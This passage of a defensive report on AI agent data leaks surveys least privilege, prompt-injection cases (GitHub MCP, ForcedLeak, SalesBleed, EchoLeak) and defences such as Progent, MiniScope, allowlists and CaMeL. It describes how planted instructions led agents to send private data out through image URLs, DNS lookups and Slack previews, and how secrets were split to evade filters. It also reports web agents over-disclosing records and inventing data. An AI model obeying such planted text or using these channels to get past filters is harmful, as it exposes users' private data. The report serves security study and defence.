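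How much detail an agent should see in error messages depends on its job, so the same company can reasonably show detailed errors to its developers' agent and very little to the agent its customers use. A booking assistant makes only a few kinds of request, and a short list of error codes can cover most of what goes wrong. A coding agent needs detailed errors from the program it is repairing, so it makes more sense to keep the errors and remove the secrets, by running the agent on a machine with test keys and no access to live systems.

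CoSnitch and the November incident show that detailed refusals and unhandled errors can contribute to leaks. They don't show how many leaks terser messages would prevent, or how many ordinary tasks those messages would cause to fail. A company can measure both on its own agent by running the same tasks with raw errors, with error codes and with a single notice that gives no details, then counting the completed tasks and the internal details that appeared on screen under each condition.

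Such a test has to cause failures deliberately, because the revealing messages often appear only in unusual conditions. MITRE suggests running a program with too few permissions, interrupting it halfway or cutting its connection to other services. It warns that there may be too many possible errors to check them all, and that automatic scanners can recognise an exposed file path but usually not a breach of privacy. Testers of an agent also have to repeat each failure several times, since the model's response may vary. They have to check both what it wrote and which tools it used after the failure.

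## How far do an agent's permissions decide what can leak?

An agent that looks elsewhere after a failure, like the coding assistant in the November incident, can find only what its permissions let it read. Permissions therefore limit what can leak, but they often let an agent read far more than its task requires.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. An airline that followed both might let a reservations clerk change the booking of any passenger the clerk can name, but not print a list of all passengers.

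A program can also misuse a permission it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but Tymshare also stored its billing records in that directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging notes.

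The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using. The code had been correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when they later gave the compiler permission to write in its directory.

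Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. A customer who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a ticket for a file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a ticket for it.

An agent that holds all of a user's access closely fits Hardy's description. Its authority comes from the user, but strangers write part of the text that determines what it does, as in the Copilot cases. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of their code handled the customer's file, so they could add a command to switch between the two authorities. A language model has no such part, although some newer designs keep track, outside the model, of where data came from.

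Common frameworks for building agents don't fill this gap by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of them and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't check whether it may make each call. The clinic's booking assistant is supposed to have a lookup tool, so only a check on each call would stop it from looking up the wrong patient.

### One connection to public and private code

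GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. An agent can read and change a user's repositories through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools to agents. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described how an outsider could use this connection to obtain private data.

Anyone can post a problem report, called an issue, in a public repository. The researchers planted an instruction in an issue on a demonstration account, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instruction, fetched information from the account's private repositories and published it in the public repository as a proposed code change. The change revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move abroad.

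In the leak formula, the issue supplied U, the account-wide access supplied R, and the public repository was the outward channel E. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the demonstration used no bug in GitHub's server, which was only working on the user's account. The mistake was to assume that permissions that are safe for a person are also safe for that person's agent. A programmer can work on both private and public code without publishing a salary at a stranger's request.

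Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, suggested letting an agent open only one repository per session. An agent that has read a stranger's issue in the public repository then can't open a private one, so R is false while U is true. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

GitHub has since added protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories, but this would not recognise a salary. A lockdown mode that GitHub (2025) introduced in December hides text written by people without permission to change the repository. This removes most of U, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had called an earlier, similar proposal crude because it would probably filter out many useful contributions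 from outsiders.

### What each way of narrowing access leaves open

**Read-only tools** can't be used to alter, delete or post anything. They would have blocked the route by which data left in the GitHub demonstration. They don't reduce what the agent can read, and another tool may still send data out. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, but Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) explains that this mode limits only the tools. It doesn't limit the access token, which is the code that proves the agent's right to use the account. A read-only token is safer because it also limits any other program the agent uses to contact GitHub. According to GitHub (2026), the server began hiding tools in January 2026 when an older type of token doesn't cover them.

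**Access limited to one task** reduces R directly, but the limit is hard to express. Many services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an app without giving it a password. An OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a type of action, such as making bank transfers, but the user's task may be to pay one bill. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes can't solve this, because the correct recipient and amount depend on the task. Its alternative, PAuth, derives the permitted operations from the user's request. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may produce overly broad permissions. Even a perfect limit leaves the agent with the data its task requires, so a mail assistant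 can still leak mail.

**Short-lived credentials** expire soon after the agent uses them, which makes a stolen token less useful and stops one task's permissions from carrying over to the next. Connected accounts often lack this limit, which is why the CoSnitch researchers could use a Gmail connection that the user had set up earlier for other purposes. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures access that outlasts its use, stresses that a system can check every action correctly and still leave permissions in place for too long. But expiry can't prevent a leak during the task, and EchoLeak took only as long as Copilot took to answer a question.

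Running an agent under **the user's own identity** is safer than using a service account that all users share. AWS warns companies building agents that if the agent doesn't pass on the user's identity, every call runs with the agent's permissions and other services can't apply the user's limits. Passing it on stops one customer from reading another's records, as the clinic's repaired lookup tool does, but it doesn't stop an outsider from directing the victim's own agent by email, as in EchoLeak. For agents that work across several systems, Microsoft (2026) also recommends giving the agent its own managed identity, with access limited to its role.

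Programmers can accidentally bring back a shared identity. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2026 flaw in GitHub's lockdown mode that affected servers with several users. The server checked everyone's requests with the first user's credentials. Docker explains that it could therefore mistake an outsider's text for trusted text and pass it to the model. The server needs to keep each user's permissions separate.

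A designer can also forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes an upper limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that narrows them for each task, and fixed rules against holding certain permissions together. A rule against reading private repositories and writing to public ones in the same session would have stopped the GitHub leak, while still allowing either permission on its own.

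### GapLeak: disclosure without an injected instruction

Broad access can cause a leak even if nobody plants an instruction. In *GapLeak* (November 2026), Cheong, Zhang and colleagues tested web agents, which fill in forms through a browser.

A user asks an agent to fill in a form and gives it a summary of the information the task requires, but the summary doesn't cover one required field. The answer is in the user's other records, which the user didn't offer but the agent can open. A person might leave the field blank, but the agent often searches the records, and everything it reads stays in its context. It may then put private material from those records in the form's optional fields, where notes suggest that extra detail would be helpful.

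The researchers use L for the sources the user authorised and H for the more sensitive sources within the agent's reach. A gap exists when a required item is in H but not in L. They built four such situations on their own websites with invented personal data: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They tested three agent programs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each combination ten times. These included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer their makers' newest models.

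The headline result is an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. This isn't the share of runs that leaked. It combines two scores, both calculated only for runs that completed the task. The score for the user's own data is

Over-disclosure = (B + V) / 2

where B is the share of sensitive categories that the agent disclosed and V is the same share weighted by how sensitive each category is. It averaged 36.2%. The other score, the share of other people's details that the agent disclosed, averaged 38.6%.

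The completion rates show more clearly how often agents disclosed too much. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Condition | Completed the task | Completed it without excess disclosure | Share of completed tasks without excess disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form, full records, no summary | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Form with encouraging notes, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
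| Same form, one item missing from the summary | 41.1% | 10.3% | 25% |
| Item missing, mild privacy guidance | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| Item missing, strict written limits | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the completion rate for the third condition as 52.8%, which would lower the last figure in that row to about 20%. Its introduction also reports that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under strict limits, but the averages imply about 22%, so the 77% probably includes failed runs.

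The ordinary form gives the clearest evidence that agents can leak information without a prompt injection. About half of the completed tasks disclosed too much even without the other form's encouraging notes, which come close to a mild injection. The standard was strict, because the researchers counted every optional field as unauthorised, though a patient might well want a clinic to have a relative's phone number. When the summary was complete, agents using the ordinary form finished 83.3% of tasks and never disclosed too much.

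The models didn't always search for a missing item. In the job application, three models invented an email address every time, and the form rejected it. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. According to the researchers, this happened because the models no longer had to deal with missing information and so responded more to the encouraging notes.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is necessary but not sufficient, but they tested it only as written instructions, which narrowed L and left H accessible to the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder meant limits that the system enforces. An agent that can't open the order history can't copy it into a form, so GapLeak is better evidence against relying on instructions than against least privilege. Such a limit is hard to enforce in a browser, though, because a shop's website that shows customers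 their order history will also show it to an agent using their logged-in session.

The researchers' remedy is a second model that compares the form with the summary just before submission and clears unauthorised optional fields. This reduced the over-disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% without affecting completion. The second model does not clear required fields, where GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details. It also relies on the form, which the website's owner writes, to identify which fields are required.

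### Permissions enforced in code

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. The rules can limit both which tools the agent may use and what inputs it may give them, for example by allowing messages only to Alice. Ordinary code then blocks any call that the rules don't allow.

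The agent may learn during the task that it needs something else, so the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, checks whether

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

meaning that the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it requires approval, so a planted instruction can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

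Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, where the share fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The protection behind the 1.0% came from the rules that the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee, because the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and careful human review of every expansion reduced them to zero. The AgentDojo setup always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, so the result is stronger evidence about blocking harmful actions than about limiting what an agent reads.

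*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls and not attacks through the model's written reply. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, data leaked through an image in the reply, so rules about tool calls would not have closed that channel.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, approach the problem through the permissions that services already offer. The agent submits a plan, and the software finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it by minimising

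c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the agent gets that permission and 0 if it doesn't, and each c is the number of operations the permission allows. As an invented example, suppose a task needs two operations. One permission covers the first and allows 5 operations in total, another covers the second and allows 4 different ones, and a broader permission covers both and allows 7. Granting the narrowest permission for each operation would allow 9 operations, while granting only the broader permission would allow 7.

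Zhu and colleagues used this method to examine the connections to other services that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six with more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection had permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although the interface described it as read-only.

MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it stops or how it affects task success. By design, MiniScope blocks calls outside the granted permissions and allows those inside them, so an agent permitted to send mail could still send it to the wrong person. Progent's rules about inputs could catch that.

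*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. Unless a developer supplies a different measure, MiniScope chooses by counting operations, so a permission to read salary letters can look narrower than one that covers ten harmless settings.

### Unpredictable needs and habitual approval

All of these methods require someone to decide what a task needs, often before the agent has begun. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the list in Alice's email, nobody knows which tools that requires until the agent has read the email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions for a coding task before the agent sees any text from the repository. This prevents a planted instruction from influencing the limit, but it also means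 the limit can't adjust to a legitimate need that appears halfway through.

Letting the agent choose its own tools and permissions doesn't work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to pick the smallest set of permissions. Commercial models succeeded in 70–83% of cases and open ones in 20–34%.

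Limits that are too narrow make an agent less useful, but the size of the effect varies. Strict written limits sharply reduced task completion in GapLeak, whereas Progent's enforced rules barely affected it on AgentDojo. The tasks and agents were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that enforced limits reduce completion less than written ones. It does show that an agent can have good security and still be useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by the attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate actions, and how much work they give the user.

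Asking a person to approve exceptions does not fully solve the problem of prediction, because people get used to approving. At the time of the GitHub demonstration, Claude's desktop app asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass calls this confirmation fatigue and adds that a prompt protects users only if they check the details of the action.

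In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, or about 500 requests, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. That is roughly 90 to 300 prompts for one service. If one of 300 prompts came from an attack, a user who approved everything would be right 299 times and would have little reason to start reading the prompts.

Fewer approval prompts should help. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. The timing of prompts also matters. Cheong and colleagues argue that approval just before an agent submits a form comes too late, because the agent has already read the private records and the user sees a form that looks complete. If the agent asks before opening a new source, the user can refuse while the data is still outside its context.

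## Why do output filters miss data on its way out?

Once private data is in an agent's context, an output check is the last safeguard against leaking it to an outsider. Copilot had several such checks, but researchers got data past them in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Researchers also got past the checks in Salesforce's agents in 2025 and again in 2026.

### Four places to check

A designer can check output at four points between the model and the outside world.

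| What the check examines | What it has to go on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | The full wording of the reply | Tool calls, and how the display software will interpret the text |
| The rendered page | The links and pictures the browser is about to use | Requests from other computers, and what a permitted site does with a request |
| The inputs of a tool call | The tool, the recipient and the content, before the tool runs | Pictures in the reply, and what the tool sets off later |
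| The network request | The destination, whichever program made the request | The reason for the request, and traffic on other companies' networks |

A filter that checks the text of a reply can catch a patient's name or a card number, but data can also leave in other ways. The display software may turn part of the text into an image request, and the agent may already have sent data through a tool. The clinic's check scanned only replies, so it missed the confirmation emails.

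By the time a browser renders a reply, the links and images are definite, and the notation the model used to write them no longer matters. A content security policy, the browser's allowlist of sites, works at this point, but it covers only requests made by the page itself. In one of the ReLeak chains that Simonovich described, Microsoft's servers made the request while processing a saved file, so the browser's policy did not apply.

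Before an email goes out, a check on the tool call can compare the recipient with the person the user named, but it can't predict what will happen after the tool has finished. In the same ReLeak chain, the tool call only saved a document, a normal action for Copilot.

A firewall or proxy can check the network requests of every program behind it, but encryption normally hides everything except the site's name unless the proxy decrypts the traffic. A company also can't inspect requests that Microsoft's servers make on its behalf.

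### How much a check on the reply misses

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent leaks data while its visible reply looks harmless. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on Qwen 2.5, a small open model, put a secret in its context, and asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. The agent sent a request to the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), but in none of 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, nothing in the reply revealed the leak.

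The 88% figure is weak evidence about commercial agents, because the model was small, the system prompt was minimal and the secret was in plain view. The 95% figure probably depends less on the model, because an agent that sends data through a tool doesn't have to repeat it in the reply.

The researchers also tested each defence in 30 runs. A rule in the system prompt against following instructions from web pages reduced successful attacks from 100% to 67%. Markers around the outside text made no difference on their own, but the rule and markers together reduced the figure to 57%. With an allowlist of sites, the agent still tried to send data in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

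That result shows that a fixed rule can work even when the model has accepted the planted instruction. But the test was easy for the allowlist, because the researchers chose a server that was clearly not on it. Lan and colleagues note that real attackers may find a permitted site that forwards requests. A second filter, which looked for suspicious addresses, also blocked everything, but its list of forbidden words included one that appears in the paper's own example of an attack address.

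trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that designers should put the security boundary at the outgoing request. Attackers can word an instruction in endless ways, while a product usually needs to contact only a limited number of sites. This is a good argument for the clinic's booking assistant, which may not need any outside sites at all. It is weaker for an agent that browses the web, because nobody can list in advance every site a user might need.

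### Why filters have gaps

A filter fails if the display software interprets text differently from the filter, as with the link notation that Copilot's filter missed in EchoLeak. A filter can also detect every dangerous item but act too late, as Copilot's cleaner did in SearchLeak.

Other filters search for secrets in a recognisable form, such as a key with a known prefix, but a model can translate, encode, paraphrase or split up the text. When Lan and colleagues split a secret across several requests, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisably sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The longer instructions needed for splitting also failed more often, and the share of runs in which anything reached the server fell from 99% to 77%. The paper reports a lower share of recognisably sensitive data for the first three requests together than for the first alone, which is impossible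 under its own definition, so the fall from 97% to 26% is more reliable in direction than in size.

One of the filters in the study measured randomness, because keys usually look more random than words. The standard measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Each p is a particular character's share of the text. The filter blocked longer values that scored above 4. But a text of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so a four-character fragment of a key scores at most 2. A salary or a diagnosis may also score low because it consists of ordinary words and numbers.

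In the researchers' test, the entropy filter and the keyword filter both let nothing through. These results are hard to interpret because the agent attempted to send data in all 30 runs without a filter, but in only 23% of runs with the keyword filter and none with the entropy filter. A filter that checks requests after the model has written them shouldn't change how many it writes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the entropy filter was active, but they don't explain how the model could have known about the filter. The test may have failed to record some attempts.

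Allowlists don't have to recognise secrets, but their protection depends on what the permitted sites do. Copilot's list included Teams and Bing, which fetched material from other sites on request. An allowlist also works only if each site still belongs to the organisation that owned it when it was added.

### ForcedLeak: a trusted site that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep customer records. Agents built on its Agentforce platform can read and act on those records. Many of these businesses also use Web-to-Lead, which copies enquiries from a public web form into the records as "leads", or possible customers. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that an agent may later read.

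The security company Noma Security used this route in ForcedLeak, which it reported to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), an instruction planted in an enquiry took effect when an employee asked the agent to process new leads. The agent then collected information about leads and put it into the address of an image. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4.

The browser's allowlist should have stopped the picture from loading, but it still included a lapsed Salesforce-related domain that anyone could buy for as little as $5. The researchers registered the domain, and the data arrived in their server's logs, according to Willison (2025). The browser applied the list correctly, but the mistake was assuming that Salesforce still owned every domain on it.

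Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the browser's list. It then began to enforce a separate allowlist, called Trusted URLs, for addresses in its agents' output. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software replaces any address not on this list with a placeholder before the browser renders the reply. This covers addresses in links, pictures and page styling, but not tool calls, which need other safeguards.

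Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records that in August 2025 Salesforce began requiring human confirmation for tool calls that take actions such as resetting a password or cancelling an order. Salesforce said it was applying this requirement to all of Agentforce's standard actions.

Recovering the lapsed domain fixed only one allowlist entry. To prevent the same failure elsewhere, a company has to remove from its allowlists any domains it no longer uses and renew the rest.

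### SalesBleed: data in the name of a site

A year after ForcedLeak, Zenity Labs got past Trusted URLs. It published its findings on 24 September 2026 under the name SalesBleed. The instruction again arrived through a Web-to-Lead form. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the agent in the test could read the customer accounts table as well as the leads table. A stranger's enquiry could therefore make it disclose company names and deal sizes.

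Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that Trusted URLs mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters, so addresses the filter should have removed stayed in the reply. As in EchoLeak, the filter and the software that used the address interpreted the same text differently.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through domain-name lookups. Before a browser can load anything from an unfamiliar site, it must look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The query can pass through several servers to one that the domain's owner controls. If the domain name contains private data, the owner can read it there, even if the browser never loads the page. Antipov describes the same leak as a picture request, which is compatible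 with this account because a picture request to a new site normally begins with a lookup.

DNS lookups can carry data out before the browser loads anything, so a filter that checks only page requests can miss the leak. Lan and colleagues' experiment didn't test DNS, so its perfect score for an allowlist doesn't show that an allowlist would stop leaks through DNS.

Agentforce could also tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. This is arguably worse than no message, because an employee who believes the software stopped an attack has less reason to report a leak.

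Zenity Labs found that data could also leak through Slack, a workplace messaging app that Agentforce can use. Slack automatically loads the page behind a link to prepare a preview, so a link in a message could send data out before anyone clicked it. PromptArmor warns of the same danger in other messaging apps, such as Telegram. A check in Salesforce's display can't stop a request that another app makes.

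The agent could also post replies in Slack without asking the user or making clear who had prompted the message. An outsider could have used this to make an agent that staff trusted send them phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. Salesforce had promised confirmation for all standard actions a year earlier. Either the company had missed this action, or the promise did not cover it.

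Zenity Labs reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. It confirmed on 19 August that Salesforce had fixed the Trusted URLs filter, though Poireault dates the fix to 18 August. By 20 August, Slack messages showed who had prompted them. By 21 September, 112 days after the report, Slack actions required the user's confirmation by default. 三村 found no CVE number for SalesBleed and no public evidence of real attacks.

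### What a sound check does

The same data can appear in many forms, so an output check is more reliable if it is based on the data's source and destination rather than its appearance. For example, a rule like Progent's that allows messages only to Alice blocks messages to anyone else, whatever they contain.

Origin is harder to track. Lan and colleagues suggest adapting taint analysis from conventional security. The software labels outside text when it arrives and gives the same label to any tool input the text influenced. If a labelled input is about to go into a network request, the software blocks it, asks the user or records the event. A four-character fragment keeps its label even though it looks harmless. The researchers did not test this, and a language model uses its whole context to produce each token, so the software can't easily determine which text influenced an input. It could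 label everything the model writes after reading outside text, but that would cover nearly everything a mail assistant writes.

Tracking where a link came from is easier. Glean, which sells a workplace search assistant, lets customers trust links that a tool returned to the model and treat the rest as possibly fabricated. A link that already existed can't contain data the model has just added. Glean can remove an untrusted link or only flag it for review. Flagging leaves the reply unchanged, so it can help staff discover a leak but not prevent one.

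The check must also finish before the software renders or sends anything, including a preview or a domain-name lookup, so users may wait slightly longer for each part of a reply.

A well-designed output filter blocks web addresses by default, including those nobody thought about. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes an assistant that removes every web address unless an administrator has added its source to a trusted list. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid patterns broad enough to allow sites that host strangers' content. It also recommends blocking images from permitted sites unless the agent needs to display them.

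Salesforce also offers a masking feature that reduces what an output check has to catch. It replaces names, card numbers and other sensitive details with placeholders before the model receives them, so the model can't encode the originals in its output. But the pattern-based version has to recognise sensitive details before it can mask them, so it can miss unusual ones.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers the wider mistake of passing a model's output to other software without checking or cleaning it enough. Because a prompt can control the output, OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions. It recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its output before other programs act on it. It also advises developers to follow OWASP's general verification standard and to encode output for where it will appear, so that a browser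 displays code as text instead of running it. Finally, it recommends keeping model-written values separate from database commands, enforcing a strict content security policy and logging outputs to detect unusual patterns.

Most of OWASP's advice is about preventing output from running as code. Encoding would stop a leak through an embedded image in an app that shows replies as plain text, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a correctly encoded email to the wrong person. One of OWASP's examples involves an assistant that sends private data to an attacker's server, but the browser policy is the only recommendation that specifically addresses where data is sent.

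### How OpenAI checks links

An agent that browses the web needs a different approach from one that contacts only a few sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, which can lead people to click through warnings without reading them.

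OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate program collects addresses from the public web, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent can automatically open any address in that collection, because an address that was already public is much less likely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

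In a separate article on prompt injection, OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and explains that the user may see the exact information the agent would send, which gives the user something specific to judge. The mechanism also applies to page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and to searches by its Deep Research agent.

OpenAI aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through the URL itself. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of planted instructions.

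Even this promise has a gap, which Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses and OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges. An agent's choice between public pages can itself convey information to whoever runs them. If the agent chooses one of M pages, that visit conveys at most

log₂ M bits

so a choice between two pages conveys one bit, enough for the answer to a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's check makes the channel much narrower without closing it. The blog suggests reusing a stored copy of a page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Its author had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

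The blog's author had told OpenAI in early 2023 that data could leak through automatically loaded images. Microsoft received a similar report about Bing Chat and generally blocked images there with a browser policy that May. OpenAI added its first link check in December 2023, but the researcher later found ways around it, and OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps did not have it. More changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks the researcher had demonstrated. Embrace The Red warns that the remaining ways around the check are still a risk, and that uneven adoption is too, because some of OpenAI's developers may not know the check exists.

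### What blocking costs

Every check that blocks by default will also block some things users want. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that when Salesforce made Trusted URLs compulsory, administrators had to list every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. On Trailhead, Salesforce's training and community site, a customer described adding all the relevant domains and still getting placeholders instead of links to their company's own help articles. Staff could read the agent's summaries but couldn't open the articles behind them.

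Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a blunter option for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio: a setting that blocks all pictures and clickable links in an agent's replies and shows a short notice in their place. A company can apply it to one environment or a group of them. The setting would suit an assistant that answers questions about holiday leave, but a shop's assistant could no longer show customers pictures of the products it recommends or link to them.

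Blocking outside pictures usually inconveniences users less than blocking links, because a mail summary rarely needs a picture from an outside server, while users often need links to check an agent's answer against its source. A designer can block outside pictures entirely and show unfamiliar links as plain text, which the user can read before deciding whether to open them. This only works if the display software doesn't turn that text back into a link or load a preview of it.

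## Can an agent be built so that no such chain can form?

Filters, warnings and training only make a leak less likely. A designer can instead make one condition in the leak formula always false by keeping untrusted text from reaching the model (U), denying the agent access to private records (R), or removing every channel to an outsider (E). Researchers have built such agents, and in published tests these agents stop nearly every attack. However, they complete fewer tasks, and their protection depends on people writing the rules correctly.

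### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for choosing which condition to remove. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

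Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, so A and B nearly match U and R. C is broader than E because it also covers actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an invented assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a stranger's email could make it forward private mail. The designer can remove A by letting the bot process only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. The designer can remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Most users would probably find only the version without C useful. Removing A also gives incomplete protection, since a friend can forward a stranger's message.

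If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. An agent can also change properties during a session, for example by researching a topic on the open web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability during the session, because the web text is still in its context. If the assistant has long-term memory, even a new session may not be a clean start, as CoSnitch showed.

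The rule is easy to remember, but it includes no method for finding every part of C. EchoLeak leaked data through an image in Copilot's reply, which a designer who listed only Copilot's tools would have missed. Meta also admits that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It is studying whether other AI agents could approve those actions, but a planted instruction might mislead them too.

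### Six designs that each give something up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects, including a reply with a link that carries data out. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each of their six designs limits what the agent can do.

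| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick a different action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Get one document wrongly included |
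| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify a value that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the model without tools | Falsify a value that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

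Suppose an assistant uses map-reduce to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is one of those invoices. A malicious file could trick the model into answering yes and be sent to the accounts department, but its author could have achieved that by submitting a real invoice. The file cannot make the assistant open other files or write to someone else.

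Most of these patterns are designed for honest users, so they would do little to protect the clinic's booking assistant, where the attacker is a patient. Plan-then-execute would base its plan on the attacker's own request. The action-selector pattern would work better. The model could choose only to show, move or cancel the logged-in patient's appointment, so no wording could make it fetch a neighbour's record. But the assistant could not handle a request its designer hadn't foreseen.

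### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies the code-then-execute pattern. Its capabilities are tags on data, related to the tickets Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL repairs a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but a second model, which has no tools, still reads it. If the text causes the second model to return the wrong email address, the planning model will send the data there without seeing the address.

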